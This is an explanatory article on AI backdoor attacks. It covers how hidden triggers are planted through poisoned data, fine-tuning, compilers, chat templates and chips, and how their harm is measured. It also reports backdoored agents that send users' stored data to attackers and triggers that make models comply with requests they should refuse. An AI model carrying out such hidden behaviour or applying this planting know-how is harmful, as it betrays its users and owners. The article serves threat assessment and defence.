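# How much harm a backdoor attack can do: attacker objectives and the properties that set the damage

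## What a backdoor attack is and what makes one more harmful than another

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in an AI model. The model works as its owner expects until an input meets a condition the attacker chose in advance, and then it does what the attacker wants. The first demonstrations, in 2017, targeted image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, describes how researchers have since extended the attack to speech, text and malware detection. The possible harm ranges from a program misreading handwritten digits to an assistant posting its user's private details to a stranger's server.

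### Training, weights and the planted behaviour

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or words converted to numbers, and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce an answer. The adjustable numbers in the formula, often millions or billions of them, are called weights. A training program sets them automatically by repeatedly running the model on examples with known answers, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer then tests the model on examples that weren't used in training. Because this process is expensive, many people start with a model someone else has trained and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as the original training, and the finished file contains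 no record of which change serves which purpose.

An attacker can manipulate the training of a self-driving car's road-sign classifier so that it reads a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, but still reads bare stop signs correctly. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a classifier in *BadNets*. The sticker is the trigger, the condition that sets the backdoor off. Reading the stop sign as a speed-limit sign is the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do. A picture with the sticker is a triggered input, and a picture without it is a clean input. A trigger can also be a phrase, a date or the length of a text.

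Gu and colleagues explain how this is possible by imagining two networks side by side. One reads signs, the other looks only for the sticker, and a final step lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the model's structure, so the attacker has to train one set of weights to do both jobs. The model still passes the customer's tests, because the test pictures contain no stickers.

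Language models can be backdoored in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as the capital of Peru, and to answer correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, a short, odd phrase came before the question, and those examples taught the models to agree with whatever the user suggested. The models were right about 88% of the time without the phrase, but those with a working backdoor almost always followed the wrong suggestion when the phrase was present. Finding the phrase by trial and error would mean searching through combinations of about fifty thousand word fragments.

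### Faults and attacks that are not backdoors

A classifier that misreads stop signs in fog has a possibly deadly fault, but no attacker chose fog as the condition for failure. Vassilev and colleagues leave such design and implementation flaws out of their taxonomy for that reason. With a backdoor, an attacker knows the condition and may be able to create it when a failure would do the most harm, so an average error rate is a poor guide to the damage.

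Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoors, because both can use stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model that its makers trained honestly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an untampered classifier read it as a Speed Limit 45 sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. These attackers had to compute a pattern that exploited a weakness already in the classifier, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can pick almost any sticker, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", and they expect backdoors to outlast any cure for those bugs,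 because the purpose of a neural network is to respond to particular features of its input.

A backdoor differs from a naturally occurring weakness more in its origin than in its behaviour. Work that Vassilev and colleagues cite found that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the training data. An assessor can measure what a suspicious sticker does to a model without knowing how the weakness got there. The origin matters later, when the assessor needs to find out who else has the same model.

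Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to plant a backdoor or cause some other fault, and much of it needs no trigger. For example, attackers have fed spam filters junk messages full of innocent words so that the filters would start to block legitimate mail. Other poisoning changes the model's answers only on a few inputs chosen in advance. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, began posting offensive messages after less than a day of talking to users, and Microsoft took it down.

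Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. That fits the sticker attack, since someone has to put the sticker on the sign. It is a worse fit for the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), where the triggers are combinations of ordinary professional terms. Victims type these terms in the course of their work, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger.

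### The ways in

Poisoning training data requires the least access of any route, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, while 100 documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish after the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that the same number would be enough to implant something more elaborate, such as a policy of stealing data, in a much larger model.

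An attacker can poison a dataset without having access to it. Developers of agents (language models that act through tools such as a web browser) often record a strong model working on live websites and train a cheaper one on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) showed that a tampered web page can mislead the strong model during recording, so that the developer collects the poisoned examples.

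An attacker who controls the training has more freedom. The attacker may be a cloud firm that trains a model for a customer, or anyone who fine-tunes a freely downloadable model and uploads the result under an attractive name. Fine-tuning in a backdoor is cheap. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a coding model produce programs that outsiders could take over.

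An attacker can also alter the weights without running the whole training. When many parties jointly train one model by sending in updates, a single participant can send a malicious update. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, lists both this route and tampering with the weights after they are loaded into a computer's memory.

A backdoor can also be placed in the software around the model. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around each user message before the model receives it, and *BadTemplate* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor made by altering the template, with no training. *ImpNet* (2022) puts the backdoor into the compiler, the program that converts a finished model into machine code, so inspecting the original weights does not reveal it. *ImpNet* was a research exercise, but the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025)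 reports that the security firm Protect AI has since confirmed insertions of this type in the wild.

Hardware is the most demanding route for an attacker. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) modified the design of a commercial chip for running neural networks so that it swaps 30 of a sign classifier's weights, 0.069% of the total, while the model runs. The classifier then labels a stop sign with the trigger as a right-of-way sign. The model file on disk never changes, so it passes an integrity check. The attacker needs access to the chip before or during manufacture and later to the finished device, which the researchers think puts the attack within reach of states and very large companies. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor placed in the model instead, with the chips left unmodified. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic act as the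 trigger, so the backdoor works on some machines and stays inactive on others.

Many of these routes end in a supply-chain attack, in which the victim receives a model, dataset or component that has already been altered. In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's commands. The term "supply-chain attack" describes only how the attack is delivered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a classification of attacks on agents, separates delivery from the attacker's objective and from the impact. This is sensible because the same poisoned download could be used for a prank or a theft.

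### Three rates, and what they leave out

Suppose a tester photographs 1,200 stop signs, 200 of them with the sticker, and runs the backdoored classifier on every picture. The counts below are invented.

| The model's answer | 1,000 clean pictures | 200 triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 970 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 198 |
| Some other sign | 26 | 1 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour (198 / 200 = 99%). Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly (970 / 1,000 = 97%). Papers usually report both, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that ASR measures how effective the attack is, while clean accuracy measures how well it stays hidden. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of clean inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour (4 / 1,000 = 0.4%).

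A backdoor's FTR, the rate at which words other than the trigger set off the malicious response, can matter a lot. In *MuTRAP* (2025), a study of backdoors in robots' planning software, the FTR was as high as 71.6% with one way of choosing triggers and at most 2.5% with another. The owner of a robot with the higher rate would soon know that something was wrong, and so might bystanders the attacker had no interest in.

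Clean accuracy and FTR do not add up to 100% in the table because 26 clean signs were misclassified, but not as the attacker's target. Papers sometimes blur the two measures. Souly and colleagues test a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and they define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. That share is 100% minus the FTR, so a model that wrote nonsense in English would score 100%.

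The backdoor may not have caused the four false triggers. A classifier without a backdoor also sometimes mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and the only way to tell is to run one on the same pictures. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, with an ASR of 89%, but the model also complied with 18% of the same requests without the trigger. The paper attributes that 18% to the model's own weak refusals.

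Even a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) does not show how harmful a backdoor is. Two backdoors with an ASR of 99% can do very different amounts of harm. One might make a program read a handwritten 7 as a 1 when a small mark appears in the corner of the image. Gu and colleagues built a similar backdoor as a preliminary experiment and called it "hardly a serious threat". The other might make an assistant with access to someone's accounts send the stored passwords to a stranger. The difference in harm would be smaller if the digit reader processed cheques for a bank.

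Researchers have demonstrated attacks similar to the second backdoor. Zhang and Pei made agents look up what they had stored about a user and send it to the attacker's server, disguised as an ordinary search request. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues backdoored leaked confidential user data in over 80% of cases. An ASR of 80% on those agents is far more harmful than an ASR of 99% on the digit reader.

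So an assessor has to start with what the attacker makes the model do. In the password thief's case, that means whether the model sends one password or all of them. The second factor is the range of inputs that trigger the backdoor, since a term that every accountant types daily will affect far more people than a string only the attacker knows. The third is reliability, which ASR and FTR measure. The assessor also needs to know how noticeable the backdoor is, to its victims and to anyone inspecting the model, and how long it lasts once owners begin to adapt the model. Adaptation can sometimes activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes an image-model backdoor with an ASR of 0.10% on arrival, the same as for a clean model, and close to 99% after the victim had customised it. The sixth factor is how many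 systems run the altered model. An estimate of total harm needs all six, because a single one can reduce the harm to zero. For example, a backdoor with an ASR of 99% does no damage if no real input ever contains the trigger.

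## Stating the attacker's objective for a classifier

An attacker's objective is easiest to state for a classifier, because a classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. A testable objective names the inputs the attacker cares about and the class the model must assign to them. It also limits how much the model's ordinary performance may suffer, since nobody will deploy an obviously bad model. "Make the car's sign reader unsafe" is not a testable objective, because no test result could show that the attack had failed.

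### The BadNets formulation

In 2017, Gu and colleagues defined the attacker's objective for a setting in which a customer hires an outside firm to train a model, then tests it on validation images the firm has never seen. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy on those images reaches a threshold, a*, which may come from a contract, the customer's experience, or a simpler model the customer trained in-house.

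The attacker is the firm, and two functions describe what it wants. P(x) equals 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. l(x) is the label the attacker wants for x. The backdoored model has to meet two conditions:

1. Its accuracy on the validation data is at least a*.
2. For every x with P(x) = 1, it answers l(x), and an honestly trained model would have answered something else.

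In the sticker attack, P(x) = 1 when x is a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and l(x) is "speed limit" for all such pictures.

The comparison with an honest model keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as attack successes. No real attack can satisfy the condition "for every x", so a tester has to replace it with an attack success rate (ASR) and should specify in the written objective, before testing, what ASR counts as success.

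The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is coarser. It sorts attacks on classifiers and other predictive models by the property the attacker violates. An availability attack stops people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. The taxonomy classes backdoor poisoning as an integrity attack.

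That is a sensible way to classify attacks and look up defences, but it puts the misread digit and the misread stop sign in the same class, integrity violations. That class doesn't specify which inputs the model gets wrong, what wrong answer it gives, how often it gives it, or how well it must perform otherwise. The label can also be slightly misleading, because a backdoor that makes every triggered answer wrong resembles an availability attack for anyone whose inputs contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard metrics such as accuracy usually expose availability poisoning, but those metrics would miss this backdoor.

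### Choosing the wrong answer

Classifier backdoors differ mainly in which l(x) the attacker chooses. In the table, y is the true class of a triggered input.

| Objective | What the attacker wants the model to answer |
|---|---|
| One class to one target | A fixed class t, but only when y is one chosen source class |
| Every class to one target | A fixed class t, whatever y is |
| Every class to a different wrong class | A class that depends on y, such as the next one in the list |
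| Untargeted error | Anything except y |

Gu and colleagues tried the one-to-one version on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They tested all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, with the worst result coming from the network meant to read 1s as 5s. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. An objective like "read 1s as 5s" doesn't specify what the network should do with a 3 that has the bright pixel. An assessor should record that too, because it determines who else the backdoor can hurt.

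Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a power-grid attack with one target for every class. They simulated a distribution network with 123 nodes and trained a model to recognise overvoltage, voltage drops and normal operation. The backdoored model was meant to report "no fault" whenever the sensor data contained the trigger, whatever the actual fault. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. Triggered readings from a healthy network can't count as successes, because a model without the backdoor should also report "no fault" for them, so P(x) has to exclude them.

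Jean and Kuniyilh list other objectives for the same detector, including false alarms and faults reported at the wrong location. Their results are harder to check against the stated aim of making the detector report no fault. They report that the F1 score for each fault class, which combines missed and false detections, fell when the trigger was present. A low F1 score shows that the model failed to identify the faults, but the score would also be low if the model had called every overvoltage a voltage drop, which would still bring out a repair crew. To test the stated aim, they needed to give the share of triggered faults that the model classified as "no fault".

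In the all-to-all version, Gu and colleagues trained the network to label each triggered digit as the next one up. The average error against the attacker's labels was 0.56%, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. The network has to recognise the digit before it can shift it, so the attacker depends on the model classifying digits accurately. The digit 9 had the highest error on both clean and triggered images, at 0.99% for each.

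Names for these objectives are unreliable, and writing out l(x) avoids the confusion. *BadBone* (2026), which attacks pretrained image models that other people adapt, uses the same shift to the next class as one of its two ways to build an untargeted attack. The other is to give each triggered training image a random wrong label. If a triggered 3 is then classified as a 7, the attack meets the general goal of misclassifying triggered images but fails the objective of Gu and colleagues, who wanted a 4.

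For the road signs, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures of US signs in three classes, which were stop, speed limit and warning. They tried three stickers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single test shows that the attack can work outside the dataset, but it doesn't give a success rate.

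### Errors with no fixed target

An attacker may accept any wrong answer. In the random-target version of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues gave training pictures containing the trigger a randomly chosen incorrect label. The resulting network classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. On signs without the trigger, its accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When they retrained one of their backdoored networks on Swedish signs, the damage that remained was also a general loss of accuracy when the trigger was present.

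With three classes, a random error can land in only two wrong classes. With more classes, a backdoor meant to be untargeted may still send most triggered inputs to a single wrong class. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *CUBA*, tested an earlier untargeted backdoor on 1,000 triggered images from one class of a ten-class task, and the model put 890 of them in the same wrong class. The earlier method had only pushed triggered images away from the right class, and Wu and Zhang think the network moved them to the nearest wrong one.

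The CUBA attack trains the model to spread its errors across several classes. An attacker has a reason to do this because many defences look for a trigger that leads to one particular class. In the full-range version, any wrong class counts as a success. In the narrow-range version, the answer must fall within a small set of wrong classes that the attacker selects. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the full-range attack caused errors on 99.8% of triggered images. The backdoored model's accuracy on images without the trigger was 93.5%, compared with 93.9% for a model with no backdoor.

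ASR alone can't tell this attack from the one that collapsed, so Wu and Zhang added a dispersibility score. If p_j is the share of successful attacks that ended in class j, and H is the number of classes, then

score = 1 − √( Σ (p_j − 1/H)² / H )

A perfectly even spread scores 1. If every error lands in one class, the score is 1 − √(H − 1)/H, which is 0.70 for ten classes. The collapsed attack scored 0.73 and CUBA scored 0.93. This minimum rises with the number of classes, reaching 0.90 for 100 classes, so CUBA's 0.97 on a 100-class task corresponds to only about 0.91 on the ten-class scale. If the objective is to scatter errors, it should include the number of classes along with the required score.

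The same formulation works for models that return more than a label if l(x) can be the whole output. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that estimate the distance to each point in a scene from a single photograph. A car might use such a model to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The attacker wants a vehicle with a white patch on it to vanish from the depth map while the rest of the map stays correct, so l(x) is the correct map with that vehicle removed. Returning the same map for every picture with the patch would be easier to define, but Guo and colleagues point out that it would look wrong as soon as the scene changed.

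Their success measure is looser than their objective. They count the share of points on the target vehicle whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, and treat a low share as a success. Across four models the share was between 17% and 33%, so most of the estimates were badly wrong. But an attack that made the vehicle appear twice as close, causing the car behind to brake, would score as well as one that made it disappear.

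### Damage without a trigger, and the limit the acceptance test sets

An attacker can also make a model worse on some ordinary inputs without using a trigger, which is called a subpopulation attack. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), one goal is for the model to classify green cars as birds and everything else correctly. This is attractive to an attacker because green cars occur naturally, so nobody has to add a trigger such as a sticker.

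The customer's acceptance test limits how much damage of this kind an attacker can do. Suppose a model without a backdoor is right on 90% of inputs, equally in every group, and the customer accepts any model that scores at least 88%. If an attacker reduces accuracy to zero on a group that makes up 2% of inputs and leaves the rest unaffected, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% = 88.2%, and the model passes. The attacker can lower overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, which is enough to make the model fail completely on a group of about 2.2% of inputs or to lower its accuracy by ten points on a group of 20%.

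A trigger removes this limit, because the validation pictures don't contain it. The network could misread every sign with the sticker and still score 90%. The limit returns if the attacker chooses a trigger that appears in ordinary inputs, because the validation set will then contain it too.

The limit is approximate. If the customer tests on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, a model with a true accuracy of 88.2% will score below 88% about two times in five by chance, so an attacker who can't see the validation set would want to leave a margin. But the damage can be greater in use, because the limit applies only to the mix of inputs in the validation set. At a clinic where the ruined group makes up 10% of patients, the model that passed at 88.2% would be 81% accurate.

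Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave this objective a form that a tester can use. The attacker chooses a filter, which picks out the group. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, compared with a model trained on clean data, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. Both are measured on new inputs, so the attack has to work on green cars in general and not only on the ones the attacker had seen. If s is the group's share of inputs, then

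loss of overall accuracy = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

The same terms cover the other kinds of poisoning. An attack is an availability attack if the filter matches every input, and a targeted attack if it matches only one. For a backdoor, the target inputs are ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and all natural inputs count as collateral, so a backdoor's intended damage is never measured by the loss of overall accuracy.

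Jagielski and colleagues planted mislabelled examples from the chosen group in the training data. In one case, 126 of them raised the error on a group of small photographs to 74%. In a large network trained on those photographs, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 61.6 percentage points of accuracy, with collateral damage of 1.3 points. Each group was roughly 1% of the data, so by the formula the attack lowered overall accuracy by about 1.9 points, two-thirds of which came from the collateral damage. A careful attacker in the 90% and 88% example would reach the limit on lost accuracy mostly because of errors that didn't help the attack.

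A clustering program had found these groups, each made up of inputs the network treats as similar. Groups that a person would name were harder to damage. On census data used to predict income, with two poisoned examples for every genuine one, the worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the worst-hit group defined by education, race and gender lost 25. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. No group in any of the experiments fell to zero accuracy, so the 2% example should be read as a worst case.

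Researchers disagree about whether a group's size affects its vulnerability. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which studied simple linear models, found large differences between groups even with stronger attacks, but no link to group size. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments, mostly on neural networks, and found that size did matter. The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average for online comments and 9 for celebrity photographs, apparently because the model never generalised from the poisoned examples to the rest of the group. The largest groups were harmed in every model. For groups of intermediate size, the damage depended on the size of the model. For example, a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists lost 2 points in the smallest language model tested and 82 in a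 larger one.

The attacker therefore needs a group large enough to poison effectively but small enough that the model still passes the acceptance test. The suitable size depends on the data. For a group of 3% of the training set, Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy losses within the group of up to 80 points on the census data, about 35 on the comments and about 25 on the photographs. If accuracy outside the group stayed the same, those losses would lower overall accuracy by 2.4, 1.1 and 0.8 points, so only the census model would fail a test that allows a 2-point drop.

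An attacker could aim to make a medical classifier miss disease in one group of patients. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled some of the positive chest X-rays from one group as "no finding", then trained a model to detect pneumonia on the altered data. The model missed more pneumonia in that group. When they targeted patients aged 60 to 80, the effect was almost as strong in two outside collections of X-rays, although that age group made up 23% of the training collection and about 40% of each of the others.

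Kulkarni and colleagues overstate their case when they call these attacks undetectable. Their measure of vulnerability compares the model's performance on a group with its overall performance, so it can be high even when overall performance has also dropped. For a group as large as all female patients, a large drop must also lower the overall figure. Anyone who computes the miss rate separately for each group, as Kulkarni and colleagues did, can easily see the attack.

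Checking each group separately also reveals unintended damage that the average can hide. In the road-sign experiments, for example, the network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points of average accuracy on clean pictures, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Knowing which groups to check is difficult. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if a learning method makes a separate prediction for each group, no purely automatic defence can rule these attacts out. Such a method predicts the most common label in each group, so whoever supplies most of a group's labels determines the prediction. They suggest that a carefully annotated validation set might help, provided the defender guesses the right groups.

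Automatic cleaning of the training data can itself cause damage that an attacker wants. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences which remove suspicious training examples also remove genuine examples from minority groups, because both look unusual. In one case this lowered accuracy for the minority group from 55% to 41%. Training methods that give unusual examples more weight to help minorities also give poisoned examples more weight, which raised the success of one poisoning attack from 0% to over 97%.

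### When a chosen error is worse than a random one

A targeted attack is often more dangerous than an untargeted one, but that depends on the consequences of each wrong answer. If the two attacks cause errors equally often, the targeted one does more harm only if its target is worse than the average wrong answer from the untargeted attack.

The fault detector can report an overvoltage, a voltage drop or "no fault". If errors are random, about half the triggered overvoltages are reported as voltage drops, and an operator still gets an alarm. An attacker who makes "no fault" the target avoids the alarm whenever the attack succeeds. If an automatic controller responds to the report, an attacker might prefer to have overvoltages reported as voltage drops, which could make the controller raise the voltage further. A fraudster who wants a bank to misread cheques has an even stronger reason to choose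 which wrong answer the model gives, since a random error could just as well reduce the amount.

For the three-class sign reader, it hardly matters whether the attack is targeted or random-target, because a car that takes a stop sign for either a speed limit or a warning sign fails to stop. The harm depends on how often the network misses the stop sign, and the random-target attack was more effective by that measure. It made the network misread 99.2% of stop signs with a yellow square, while the targeted attack made it read 90.3% of them as speed limits.

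The gap could grow in a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published adversarial stickers, which need no backdoor, on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect. One likely cause was that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

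No one has run the BadNets road-sign networks in such a car, but a rough calculation shows how repeated classification could widen the gap between the two attacks. Suppose the car classifies a stickered stop sign ten times, each time independently, and the targeted network is correct whenever it doesn't classify the sign as a speed limit. The chance that it misses the stop sign all ten times is 0.903¹⁰, or about 36%. For the random-target network, the chance is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. Successive video frames look much alike, so the classifications wouldn't be independent and the true gap would be smaller. Still, an objective for a moving car should define success over the whole approach to the sign rather than as a percentage of photographs.

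### A specification for the stop-sign attack

The left-hand column below works for any classifier. The entries describe the yellow-square attack, and the last column gives what Gu and colleagues measured. They set no numerical thresholds themselves, so the 88% and 90% thresholds are illustrative.

| Item to fill in | Stop-sign attack | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Model and use | Network that sorts US road signs into stop, speed limit and warning, for a self-driving car | Tested on photographs, not in a car |
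| NIST class | Integrity | Not applicable |
| Triggered inputs, P(x) = 1 | Stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom | Bomb and flower stickers also tested |
| Required answer, l(x) | "Speed limit" | Given for 90.3% of triggered stop signs |
| Rate that counts as success | At least 90% of triggered stop signs that an honest network would not read as speed limits | 90.3% is for all triggered stop signs, so this is still to be computed |
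| Overall accuracy on clean inputs | At least a* = 88% | 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network |
| Accuracy for each class | No limit, because the customer checks only the overall figure | Speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% |
| Same trigger on other inputs | Left open by the attacker | Not reported for warning and speed-limit signs |
| Unit of success | One approach to the sign, if the car remembers signs; otherwise one picture | Pictures only |
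| Direct consequence | The car enters the junction without stopping | Not tested |

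## Stating the attacker's objective for a language model or agent

For a classifier, a tester can compare each answer with l(x), the label the attacker wants, and count the matches. This is harder for a language model because many different replies can serve the same attacker. If the attacker wants instructions for breaking into a neighbour's router, a numbered list, a chatty paragraph and an answer in French would all work. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. With an agent, the attacker cares about what happened to the victim's computer, which the output text may not show.

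### Replacing the label with a rule

The objective therefore needs a rule, J. It takes the input, the model's output and, for an agent, the state of the computer afterwards. J equals 1 if the attacker would count the result as a success and 0 if not. The two BadNets conditions then become:

1. On clean inputs, the model works well enough for the victim to accept it, and J equals 1 no more often than it would for an honest model.
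2. On triggered inputs, J equals 1 in at least a stated share of attempts.

J can be a short program that searches for an exact phrase or identifies the language of a reply. When many wordings would meet the objective, testers usually have another language model judge each reply. When the output is an action, they carry it out on an isolated computer and check what changed.

A judge's mistakes distort the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a judge mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance and 10% of compliant answers for refusals. A backdoor with a true ASR of 60% would score 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, and a clean model that refused everything would score 5%. Testers can correct for this by checking a sample of verdicts by hand. The written objective should name the judge, because ASRs from different judges don't measure quite the same thing.

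A written rule also helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because they can still recognise the target behaviour when it appears. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes a defender like this, who has the weights and knows the attack objective but has never seen the training data.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues keep the classes of availability, integrity and privacy, and add a fourth, misuse enablement, for attacks that get around the owner's technical restrictions on how a system is used, such as training to refuse harmful requests. The taxonomy's index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under misuse. However, its text describes a backdoor phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, removing the restrictions on any request. An assessor should therefore classify a backdoor attack by its target behaviour.

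The objectives below are listed roughly in order of how much harm one activation can do, from least to most. An activation is one occasion on which a triggered input produces the target behaviour. The order is only typical, since a slanted answer to a minister could do more harm than a deleted folder.

### Gibberish, German and slanted answers

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish mostly wastes its victims' time. The user sees the problem at once and can ask again or switch to another model. The damage is greater if a program passes the output on without anyone reading it.

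Souly and colleagues used this objective for their main experiment because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to continue text. Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability p_i to each token that actually comes next. Over n tokens,

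perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p_i )

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

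The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every training run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

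The smallest number of documents that worked, 250, had raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share about 22 times higher than for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. If the required number really is constant, a larger training set makes the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to put the same few documents.

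The perplexity threshold suits this attack better than unusable text in general, because a model stuck repeating one word would be just as useless but its output could have low perplexity.

For their English-to-German backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The user notices the switch to German immediately, and it does little harm unless they can't read German. The researchers wanted a target behaviour that is easy to score, with a score that doesn't depend on the model's ability. A harmfulness score, by contrast, can rise simply because a model writes better answers. The German backdoor is also closer to a damaging attack than gibberish is, because the model still writes sensible text and changes it only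 in the way the attacker chose.

A slanted answer is harder to spot because it reads well. It harms both the reader and the person or company it is slanted against. Souly and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. The security firm Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), points out that a manipulated model can cause harm without breaking, by influencing decisions in ways that are difficult to detect.

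A single output can't prove a slant, so J has to apply to many outputs. The tester then has to compare the result with a clean model's. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain supplier in 30% of its answers, and the backdoored model does so in 45% of triggered answers. Then only about a third of the triggered recommendations are due to the backdoor. Testing for a secret loyalty, where a model favours one party across many kinds of task, would require the same comparison for each kind.

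### Answers the model should refuse

When the attacker's objective is misuse enablement, the person who types the trigger wants the harmful answer and won't report it. The victim is whoever that person later uses the answer against, and they never see the conversation. Only the company that runs the model might notice, if it reads its logs.

An attacker who has a model's weights has little need for this kind of backdoor, because they can train the refusals out directly. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a separate attack, fine-tuning circumvention. A backdoor is more useful against a model on a company's own servers, where an attacker may be able to add some training data but can't change the weights directly. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this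 less than that of poisoning web text.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger came after them. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to classify whether each reply complied. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it. It also complied 7% of the time when the trigger was replaced with a similar phrase.

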